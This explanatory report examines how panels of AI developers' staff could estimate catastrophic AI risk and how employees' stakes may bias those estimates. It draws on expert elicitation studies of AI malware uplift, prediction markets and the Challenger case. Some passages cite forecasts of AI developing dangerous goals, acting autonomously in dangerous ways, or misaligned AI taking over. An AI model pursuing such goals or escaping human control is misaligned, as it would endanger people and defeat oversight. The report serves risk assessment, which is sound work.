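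Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. One of their best questions was whether an outside evaluator would find by 2030 that a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways. A typical pair of opponents had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer could be expected to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

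The groups disagreed more about the distant future: how long AI would take to surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out others after arriving. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

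A one-day SHELF session is unlikely to achieve what the project could not in eight weeks. But the project never asked participants what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing both sides, and SHELF relies on that step when people will not change their minds. The project would have tested the step severely. It had most of SHELF's other elements, including an exact definition, shared reading, private forecasts and moderated discussion. It had no group of developers' staff, and because the organisers chose people for their disagreement, the average of the two medians would not show what experts in general think.

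### The chance that criminals succeed with malware

Other researchers have asked experts about one step of an attack at a time, rather than about catastrophe as a whole. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how much a language model would help a criminal gang create and install malware at a large company. They invited 20 specialists to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, four dropped out before or during the session, and the remaining seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues left out some answers because two experts had misread the question.

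The experts considered five cybersecurity tasks from the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest task its model could solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read and give a private estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise it.

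The organisers told the experts that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts estimated that the models of early 2025 raised this to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The best score on Cybench reached 82% by the end of 2025, so real models were by then close to the one in the second estimate.

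The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. These are the published estimates for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, expert 1 | 55% | 60% |
| Group A, expert 3 | 40% | 55% |
| Group A, expert 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, expert 5 | 35% | 33% |
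| Group B, expert 7 | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a great deal. Group B thought that solving neat, isolated puzzles shows little about the messy work of creating real malware. A SHELF session with either group alone would probably have produced a confident distribution that left out the other group's view. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a good reason to run two panels on the same question if a company can spare the staff.

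The workshop also shows the effects of rushing the definition. Experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or just once, and they answered with different assumptions. Some felt pressure to raise their figure for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. On the easiest task, all seven final answers lay between 25.5% and 30%, which might reflect sound judgement or just anchoring on the 25%.

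A SHELF facilitator would have settled the definition first and asked the experts for a practice judgement. Asking for the share of such gangs that succeed would also have let the experts give quartiles.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Many of the same researchers extended this work in December 2025 with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. A panel of nine cybersecurity experts, using a procedure based on the IDEA protocol, provided estimates only for the ransomware model, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability. For the other eight kinds of attack, language models playing the part of experts estimated how much AI would help, and one human expert checked these estimates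 for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The human panel disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The panel also disagreed more when the imagined AI could solve harder tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most dangerous systems.

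The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet. Its main value is that critics can point to the number they dispute. Someone who thinks the total is ten times too high can check whether the error is in the estimated number of attackers or the estimated damage from each attack.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains how to combine experts' answers into an overall estimate. For each quantity, an expert gives the most likely value and a range, and software fits a curve. The software then draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. Unlike SHELF, the method does not have experts agree on a shared distribution. The most likely value is also a poor guide to skewed quantities such as damage. The hope is to apply the method to biological weapons and loss of control, where experts would have far fewer past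 cases to draw on than they do for ransomware.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Panels are slow and expensive, so *Scalable Delphi* tested whether language models could replace the human experts. Each panel had five simulated experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all running on the same model. To check the panels against known answers, the researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' rates. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply averaging the other agents' rates.

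The simulated experts were overconfident, as people are. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set. Those running on the same model also gave similar estimates. In the ransomware study, two simulated experts on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after seeing the group's feedback. The same simulated expert on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the feedback and 4.4 after. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore not much better than one, and giving colleagues at one company different job titles might create the same false impression of variety.

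The researchers also repeated the malware workshop, in which the two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points over the five tasks. GPT-5.1's panel was 5.0 points from Group A, while Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points away and generally gave higher estimates. Agreement with Group A doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was right, because nobody knows the true rate.

The ransomware study's most useful result for a staff panel came from an ambiguous question. It asked how much money criminals would get from an attack, and the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Organisers could likewise test draft questions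 on a language model before putting them to employees. The models lack the inside knowledge that makes staff worth asking, unless the organisers include it in the briefing, in which case the company may prefer to ask the people who wrote the briefing.

### What employees have said in public

In September 2026, several current and former employees of AI developers estimated the probability of human extinction. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate after Jacob Coxon, a colleague at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his 10% figure applied to a future without proper safeguards.

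Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave a figure for AI risk in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters report on the project, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes two more figures, one of them second-hand.

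| Person | Employer | Probability of extinction | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Ten years | No proper safeguards |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | None given | None given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

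These estimates can't be averaged. Two are only lower limits, so "at least 10%" might mean 11% or 60%. Two have no end date. Williams's figure applies only to one possible future. Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% in that future and 5% otherwise, and thinks that future has a 30% chance of happening. Their overall probability is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 24.5%, just over a third of the 70% a headline would report if it left out the condition.

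The four people are also not a representative sample of their companies' staff. Palisade Research was collecting warnings, and an employee who puts the risk at one in ten thousand has little reason to record a video about it. These statements show that some well-informed people inside the companies give high probabilities, but they can't show how common such views are.

Executives have also given figures. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and about 20% for Elon Musk. These are estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, though Scribner notes that people define it differently. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who used to work at Google, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026. He also told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is making "a wild guess".

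The speakers went through hardly any of SHELF's steps before giving these figures. No facilitator agreed on a definition with them, showed them the same evidence or asked what would surprise them. They may have thought hard about their numbers, but a reader can't tell which parts come from inside knowledge of models and which from a general view of the world.

### Surveys that include company staff

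In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. The best-known survey is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who questioned researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, where company scientists publish alongside academics. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the medians from such surveys as 5% to 10%.

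Kauk put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, running each five times, and the answers were about 10%. This is weak support for the researchers' figure because models learn from human-written text, which includes a great deal of discussion of AI risk and of this survey.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These views on policy can't be turned into a probability. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of extinction might want a slowdown, while another who sees a 10% chance might oppose one because they expect a rival country to carry on.

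Large surveys omit the steps that make SHELF slow. Respondents answer alone, usually in a few minutes, without a dossier, training or any chance to hear an objection. They give only one number, so nobody learns what would change their estimate. Because they have many respondents, these surveys can show how widely views differ within a profession, which a panel of six can't.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. This is a much better question for employees than one about extinction, because they could observe the model's abilities. But the question had few answer options, so the counts show how many people leaned each way, not how sure each person was. The survey also did not ask how capability leads to risk, which would have been the most useful topic for a panel to debate.

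A SHELF panel could have estimated a quantity instead, such as the percentage of 50 typical junior research tasks that Opus 4.6 would complete without help. Someone could then have given the model those tasks and compared each panellist's estimate with the result.

### How wording changes the answer

Some differences in wording change the event being estimated, so the answers should differ. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, the same 22 participants answered two such questions. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the median estimate was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. For a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. These harms included AI halving the human population or causing people to report that their lives were much worse. The two groups disagreed largely about timing and about how bad the outcome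 would be.

Extinction alone is also narrower than what many people have in mind when they think of AI risk. One reader of that project's results, who otherwise shared the concerned group's probabilities, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. An employee with the same views could truthfully answer 4% to an interviewer who asked about extinction and 20% to one who asked about extremely bad outcomes.

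The conditions a forecast assumes matter just as much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how fast competing developers would choose to go, using two probabilities of catastrophe. One, 75%, comes from forecasters who assume that AI develops at full speed. The other, 25%, comes from an estimate of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 that makes no such assumption. Compared with following common rules, racing raises the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points with the first figure and by 21 with the second. The argument for coordination holds in both cases, but how strong it looks depends heavily on which question the forecasters were answering.

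Other effects of wording are harder to justify. Grace and colleagues gave different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", but 10% when the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a specific cause probably made it easier to imagine, as the fuller diagram did for the car mechanics. But the doubling exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

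Results also depend on whether a survey asks for a number at all. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in industry, universities and government what worried them most about AI and let them answer in their own words. Existential risk was much less prominent in their answers than its place in public debate would suggest. This is consistent with a median of 5%, because a researcher can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something that is already happening. But a question that mentions extinction makes everyone consider it, and some who answer "5%" may never have thought about it before.

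A panel of six employees is too small to reveal the effects of question wording. If organisers gave three of them one version of a question and three another, ordinary disagreement would hide any difference. They would do better to test several versions on a few hundred colleagues beforehand, and to look for pairs of answers that can't both be right, such as a specific scenario rated more likely than the broader event that includes it.

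## How employees' stakes affect their estimates

Careful wording of a question can't stop an employee from wanting a particular answer. Someone who works at an AI developer may own shares in it, have friends who run its safeguards, or have joined it to prevent the catastrophe the question is about. Each of these could change the figure the employee gives, though not all in the same direction.

### Motivational bias and errors of reasoning

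Motivational bias is the distortion of an estimate, deliberate or not, by what the estimator wants or fears. For example, a contractor might underestimate a project's cost to win the job. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, contrast motivational bias with cognitive bias, a systematic gap between a person's answer and the one a formal rule would give. Anchoring is a cognitive bias. When people on O'Hagan's courses estimated the number of Muslims in England and Wales, the order of the questions changed their answers, even though they had nothing to gain from the number.

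Imagining a person's interests reversed can help distinguish motivated bias from anchoring. An engineer who anchors on last quarter's failure rate would still do so after moving to a rival company. If the engineer's estimate of the old employer's risks rose soon after the move, without any new evidence, motivation would be the more likely explanation.

Most of SHELF's steps guard against errors of reasoning, some of which disappear once people see the logic. For example, few people keep insisting that a specific scenario is more likely than the broader event that includes it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, however, consider all motivational biases hard to correct. Writing a judgement privately keeps colleagues' figures from influencing an employee, but the employee's own hopes can still bias the estimate.

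The two kinds of bias can look the same. Software developers tend to underestimate how long a project will take, even when nobody is pressing them for an early date. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt give this as an example of unconscious motivational bias, but the developers may simply fail to think of everything that could go wrong, like the car mechanics with the shortened diagram. An optimistic estimate therefore doesn't prove that someone's stakes caused it.

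The evidence for motivational bias is also uneven. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite studies in which people overestimated the chances of outcomes they wanted, and others in which people exaggerated possible harm out of caution. They found only anecdotal evidence that experts slant estimates to favour a decision they prefer. Critics of AI developers would worry about this bias most, since a low estimate of risk makes it easier to release a model.

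### False reports, slanted beliefs and selection

Suppose six employees put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, and a critic replies that their stakes made the figure too low. The critic could mean that the employees lied. An employee who believes the probability is 5% may write down 1% because the head of research will see the answer. A private bet would expose the lie, because the employee would still bet as if the probability were 5%.

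The critic could also mean that the employees believe the risk is 1% because they want to believe it. An employee may read reassuring test results quickly and search worrying ones for flaws. A proper scoring rule wouldn't change this employee's estimate, because they would bet at 1%.

Selection can distort a panel's average even if every member reasons well and answers honestly. Suppose six employees put the risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 25%, which average 6%. If the most worried one resigns, the average falls to 2.2%, although nobody has changed their mind. People who think the work is too dangerous may also never apply. But a company known for its safety research attracts applicants who already think the risk is high, so selection can also raise the average.

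### Pressures towards a low figure

Employees who own shares lose money if bad news lowers the price. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so its shareholding staff can now see daily how the market reacts to news about the company. As an invented example, suppose an employee owns shares worth $2 million, and the price would fall by 3% if a staff panel published a probability of 10% instead of 1%. The employee would lose $60,000. The true effect on the price could be zero, but fear of a loss is enough to put pressure on the employee.

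Employees who own shares in the developer have a financial interest in the published risk estimate. They also have a reason to want good safeguards, because a catastrophe would hurt shareholders along with everyone else. These interests conflict when a frank estimate would cost employees money now and the harm it might prevent is uncertain and years away.

Careers and friendships can also affect employees' estimates. An employee who gives a high risk figure may worry about missing a promotion or losing access to confidential projects. Someone who estimates how often a filter fails is also judging the work of the colleagues who built it, and perhaps their own.

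Employees may also fear how outsiders would use their estimates. A regulator could cite a 5% estimate as grounds for delaying a model. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could present it as evidence that the company knew of the danger. If a company lawyer explained this to a panel just before the session, every panelist might give a lower estimate, even if the lawyer asked no one to lie.

Finally, it is unpleasant to believe that one's own job might contribute to a million deaths, and a lower estimate makes it easier to go to work. Employees would feel this pressure even if they owned no shares and nobody else saw their answers.

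### Pressures towards a high figure

A safety team's work seems more important if the risk is high, and a high estimate may bring the team more staff and computing power. In *Quantifying Intra-Organisational Risks*, Anderson, Walls and colleagues describe a similar incentive at the energy company Scottish Power. Every year, hundreds of engineers there rate the probability and severity of possible failures on five-point scales. Multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score from 1 to 25, which helps the company decide where to invest.

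Anderson and colleagues interviewed four engineers, each with at least 20 years' experience. The engineers knew that a high score could bring money to their own plant, but the interviewers found no evidence that anyone had exploited this. Four interviews would probably not reveal inflated scores, since people rarely volunteer that they inflated a figure.

Some employees joined an AI company because they thought AI was dangerous and wanted to make it safer. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they might conclude that they had built their careers on a mistake. Others want governments to slow AI development and may see a high estimate as a way to help.

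An employee may exaggerate to cancel out other people's bias. Suppose one member of a six-person panel believes the risk is 5% and expects the other five to say 1%. If the organisers use a simple average, that member has to say 25% to bring the result to 5%. SHELF's discussion makes this harder, because the others will ask for the reasons behind the 25%.

Caution also raises estimates. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that environmental risk analysts often choose pessimistic assumptions on purpose. The effect compounds when probabilities are multiplied. If an expert overstates each of four probabilities by half, their product is about five times too high.

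Executives and sales staff have a different reason to talk about danger. A model that could help destroy civilisation sounds like a powerful product, and investors may conclude that it could also transform the economy. This reason applies only to estimates of what a model can do, because a high estimate of how often its safeguards fail makes the company look careless.

The same employee might therefore overstate both a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards. In the earlier biological attack example, the four steps had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.3%. If the employee raised the first to 0.75 and halved the third to 0.05, the total would be 0.23%. The two serious distortions would almost cancel out, and nobody could detect them from the total.

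### Why the net direction is unknown

Many employees feel pressure both to raise and to lower their estimates. A safety researcher who owns shares might gain a larger budget from a high estimate but lose money on the shares. The pressure also depends on who will read the estimate. The researcher has a reason to aim high if the reader is a committee that sets the safety budget, but nearly everyone at the company has a reason to give investors a low figure.

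Comparing employees' estimates with outsiders' does not show whether employees' stakes bias their estimates. If employees say 1% and outside specialists say 5%, the employees may be biased, or they may know about safeguards that the specialists have never seen. Outsiders, such as an academic who has spent ten years warning about AI, have stakes as well.

Courts and historians often give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. This works poorly for developers' staff because it is unclear which answers serve their interest. If the head of a safety team gives a high probability, that goes against the company's commercial interest but makes the team seem more important. Some employees have publicly given high figures, which shows that stakes do not lower everyone's estimates, but these employees chose to speak out and may not be typical.

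The direction of bias is easier to guess for narrower questions. Engineers who estimate how often their own filters fail have several reasons to underestimate the rate and few to overestimate it. For the overall probability of catastrophe, there is no good basis for assuming a bias in either direction, or for assuming that the pressures cancel out.

### Optimism in drug companies

The experts in GSK's SHELF sessions had most of the kinds of stakes that an AI developer's staff would have. Many belonged to the project team for the drug in question or treated patients who needed a new medicine. Dallow and colleagues report that when there was little data, experts tended to describe the effect they hoped to see instead of the one they expected, a problem the paper calls "aspiration vs belief." They also warn that experts may be too optimistic, intentionally or not. The physicians were often motivated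 by concern for patients, so removing financial interests would not have removed the bias.

Dallow and colleagues write from experience. They don't compare the panels' forecasts with the trial results, so readers can't tell how large the bias was or how much of it SHELF removed. For a combination of two rhinitis drugs, the experts were less hopeful than a statistical model. Their distribution implied about a 55% chance that the next trial would succeed, compared with about 80% from the model. GSK's team then favoured staggering its two large trials to avoid paying for both before it knew more.

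One case with a known outcome comes from Novartis. Holzhauer and colleagues held their session on the asthma drug fevipiprant in July 2019, when the final trials were nearly complete but nobody had seen the results. All five experts were company employees, and two worked on the drug. To succeed, the drug had to win approval, reduce serious asthma attacks by at least 40% and improve a measure of lung function by at least 120 millilitres.

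The panel's judgements, combined with the company's other estimates, gave a 4% chance of success. The chance was 41% with a looser target of a 30% reduction in attacks and no requirement for lung function. The results all but ruled out the original targets, and Novartis did not apply for approval in asthma. Holzhauer and colleagues think a similar estimate made at the start would have been lower than the company's original one, although the 2019 panel had evidence that did not exist at the start.

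This shows that employees can give a sober forecast about their own company's product. But it is a single case, as Holzhauer and colleagues stress, and a panel that had said 20% would also have looked right. The conditions were also favourable. Novartis had decided four years earlier to run the trials, so a low estimate could not have led to anyone's project being cancelled. The company also chose this drug partly because the trial results would soon be available for comparison.

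Staff at AI developers would judge risks while their company was still deciding what to release. Unlike a drug team, they might never find out whether they had been too optimistic.

### Bets inside Google, Ford and Koch

Prediction markets provide better measurements of employees' optimism. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works roughly as a probability. Google began running such markets for its staff in 2005, mostly on whether it would meet its quarterly goals. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied trades by 1,463 employees. Outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by ten percentage points on average. In markets with only two possible outcomes, employees traded the good one at an average price that implied a 46% chance, but those contracts paid off only about 20% of the time.

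In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that the optimism came from markets on whether projects would finish on time. Employees were not clearly too optimistic about product quality or demand, and they leaned pessimistic about outside news. People on a project's team and their friends, who made 10% of the trades, tended to bet on good outcomes, as did new employees. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned more from their trades.

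A wish to impress managers may explain some of the optimism, but not all of it. When Google's share price rose by 2% in a day, prices for good outcomes were three to four percentage points higher, and the effect disappeared within days. Employees trying to make their projects look good would have had no reason to bet differently when the share price moved. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think mood, overconfidence, inexperience and deliberate bets all contributed. At a listed AI company, a panel's estimate might also depend slightly on how the company's shares moved that morning.

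Google's employees did not always flatter the company. They once bet heavily that it would fail to hire a particular kind of senior executive, a goal it had missed for six quarters. Google changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

Results at two other companies suggest that employees' bias depends on what they are forecasting. Ford's employees were too optimistic about which new car features customers would like. At Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and other basic materials, selected employees bet on events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections, and their forecasts showed almost no bias. Koch's traders may have differed from Google's in other ways, but Google's employees were also optimistic mainly about things they controlled.

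Good calibration on seed questions about neutral subjects is little evidence that developers' staff are well calibrated where they have a stake. An employee could give excellent estimates of laboratory infections or a rival's banned accounts and still be far too hopeful about their own company's safeguards.

The optimistic bias in Google's markets faded over about two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against it and people who traded badly tended to stop. Both changes depended on quarterly results, which a question about catastrophe can't provide. Google's early markets are therefore a better guide to bias among AI staff than its later ones. The rewards at Google were also small, about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, so staff with large shareholdings could face much stronger pressure.

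### Engineers and managers before the Challenger accident

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

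Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights, while the managers' estimate implied a 0.025% chance. A single accident was therefore enough to discredit the managers' figure.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. NASA's managers may have wanted to assure the government of the shuttle's safety to keep its funding, or they may have "sincerely believed" the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He did not decide whether it was a false report or a mistaken belief, even after an official investigation.

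The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, recalculated the risk of the early flights using what the agency had learned in 30 years of flying. According to collectSPACE, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster. These modeled estimates suggest that the engineers' figure was about ten times too low.

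The case does not isolate the effect of stakes, because the engineers also knew the hardware better than the managers did. It shows that people in one organisation can give estimates of the same danger that differ a thousandfold, so a figure from "NASA" or from "Anthropic's staff" means little unless readers know which staff gave it. It also shows that the more accurate group can share a large error. Asking a hundred more engineers would probably not have corrected that error, because their answers would also have been near 1 in 100.

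### Why asking more employees does not help

Averaging employees' estimates tends to cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error they all share. If every employee's stakes lead them to divide the odds of catastrophe by three, the average odds will be too low by that factor whether the survey includes six employees or 6,000.

The uncertainty added by an unknown shared bias is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If a panel reports a probability of 2%, the odds are 2 to 98 and the log-odds are ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89. Suppose the panel's shared bias is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.15 in log-odds. A bias of one standard deviation then multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.2.

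On a normal curve, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre:

−3.89 − 1.96 × 1.15 = −6.15, which is a probability of 0.2%

−3.89 + 1.96 × 1.15 = −1.64, which is a probability of 16%

So there is a 95% chance that the panel would have given an estimate between 0.2% and 16% if its members had had the same evidence but no stakes. The calculation does not use the number of employees.

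Employees also differ from one another. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and the organisers average everyone's log-odds, which is equivalent to a logarithmic pool with equal weights. The table shows the 95% range around a reported 2%, with and without the shared bias.

| Number of employees | No shared bias | With the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% to 28% | 0.05% to 45% |
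| 6 | 0.6% to 6.3% | 0.16% to 21% |
| 16 | 1.0% to 4.1% | 0.19% to 18% |
| 100 | 1.5% to 2.7% | 0.21% to 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% to 2.2% | 0.21% to 16% |

Going from six employees to 100 makes the result much more precise if the employees don't share a bias, but if they do, almost all the improvement comes from the first few. A survey of 1,000 employees would look very precise even if they shared a bias, because its organisers would normally calculate only the range in the middle column.

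Nobody has measured the standard deviation for AI developers' staff, but the Google markets suggest that 1.15 is not too high. Employees there priced good outcomes at 46%, but those outcomes happened about 20% of the time, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds. The gap between NASA's managers and engineers was about 6.9 on the same scale. If the standard deviation for AI staff were only 0.5, the range would narrow to 0.8% to 5%.

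An unknown bias also changes the probability that a decision-maker should use, even if it is equally likely to raise or lower the panel's estimate. The range of possible unbiased figures extends much further above 2% than below it, so their mean is about 3.5%. A regulator who would accept the panel's judgement if its members had no stakes should therefore act on 3.5%.

Employees can agree closely even when their estimates are biased, because a shared bias shifts all their answers in the same direction. Colleagues also pick up opinions from one another. Cowgill and colleagues found that bets at Google were most alike among people who shared an office, and less alike the further apart people sat on the same floor. Staff moved offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could check that like-minded people had not chosen to sit together.

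METR wanted a larger sample for Anthropic's staff survey, which would have made the result depend less on which employees happened to answer. But if working at Anthropic made all of them a little too confident or too worried, surveying the whole company would not have corrected that bias.

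## Ways to reduce or correct for the effect of stakes

Asking more employees doesn't remove a bias they share, so the organisers have to address the stakes directly. No single remedy corrects every effect of the stakes. Paying people for honesty may prevent false reports, but it can't correct a sincere bias or make up for the absence of worried colleagues who have resigned.

### Declaring interests

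If the SHELF 1 form shows that five of six panellists own shares in the company, readers know to treat the estimate with caution, but they can't correct it because they don't know how much the shareholdings affected it or in which direction.

Declaring an interest also does little to change what people believe. Bojke and colleagues point out that motivational bias can distort people's judgement even when they know about their conflict and try to be honest. An employee who has just declared $2 million in shares will still remember reassuring test results more easily than worrying ones.

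The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* advises against choosing experts who work for companies that hold or want a licence, unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community. AI developers' staff would meet that exception for only some questions, so a regulator that copied this rule would ask them about filters and leaks, and ask other people about death tolls.

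The NRC guidance also repeats an older recommendation to treat close working relationships, and opinions that no evidence could change, as possible conflicts. A form for AI staff should therefore cover more than money. It could ask whether the employee built the safeguard in question, who decides their promotion, and what they have said publicly about AI risk. The published version should give shareholdings only in broad bands, since colleagues could easily work out which of six panellists owns $10 million in shares.

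### Anonymous or named answers

SHELF's records leave out who said what, but the NRC wants experts who are willing to be publicly identified with their judgements, because users want to know where a judgement came from. Naming people may discourage careless answers, but it suits experts who mostly don't work for the companies concerned. An AI developer's employees could face consequences at work if their names appeared beside their estimates.

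Anonymous records hide employees' identities from readers, but not from the people in the room. During an NRC project on valve leaks in reactors, agency specialists attending as observers joined a technical discussion to make sure the experts were answering the right question, and the experts felt pressured by them. An AI company's vice-president could put similar pressure on employees without speaking. Company observers should stay out of the room and send any factual corrections to the facilitator in writing.

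Full anonymity also lets an employee write 50% just to make a point. One solution is to give each employee a code that only an outside custodian can match to a name. The custodian can then score the employee's answers over several years without telling the company whose they are.

### Benchmarks for AI

GSK shows its experts past success rates, which Dallow and colleagues call "portfolio priors". These rates are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone being unbiased. AI companies have similar records for some of the steps towards a catastrophe. The organisers could find out how often earlier filters failed in outside tests, how many incidents came to light only months later, and how often a company had to raise its own risk ratings. They should show the experts these figures only after the experts have made their private judgements, so that the figures don't become anchors.

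Organisers could also use past answers to correct new ones. Suppose staff gave an average probability of 80% to good outcomes, such as a safeguard passing its test, but only 65% of those outcomes happened. The odds were 4 to 1 in their forecasts and 1.86 to 1 in reality, so staff overstated them by a factor of about 2.15. If the same staff give a new safeguard a 90% chance of working, organisers would divide those odds of 9 to 1 by 2.15. The corrected odds are about 4.2 to 1, or 81%, which raises the estimated chance of failure from 10% to 19%.

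This correction suits questions much like the ones used to measure the bias. Applying it to the probability of catastrophe would be a mistake, because the bias there may be in the opposite direction. Employees who expect a correction can also defeat it by saying 95% instead of 90%.

### Outsiders, rivals and former staff

Outside members can ask questions that a colleague would find awkward to ask, but they rely on insiders for most of the facts and may not notice what the insiders leave out.

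Staff from rival developers know the technology better. They have no reason to protect the first company, though they might enjoy embarrassing it, and they share the industry's general hopes and fears about regulation. Using several companies therefore removes only part of the bias. In the earlier calculation, a shared bias with a standard deviation of 1.15 in log-odds gave a range of 0.2% to 16% around a reported 2%. Suppose half of that variance comes from the particular company and half from the industry. Averaging four companies reduces the standard deviation to:

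√(1.15² / 2 + 1.15² / 8) = 0.91

The range narrows to between 0.3% and 11%. Each additional company would narrow it further by less, because the half of the variance that comes from the industry would remain.

Companies are unlikely to show rivals their unreleased models, so separate panels at each company are more practical than a mixed one. Each panel should include someone who left recently, even though former staff can have grievances and their knowledge soon goes out of date, because the people most worried about the risk may have resigned. Organisers should choose invitees at random from a list of qualified people, instead of letting managers nominate them, and publish how many refused.

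The facilitator can influence the result without giving any estimates, for example by challenging only the high ones. A facilitator who hopes the developer will hire them again also has a stake in the result. Someone other than the developer should therefore appoint the facilitator and pay the full fee in advance.

### Letting staff argue but not decide

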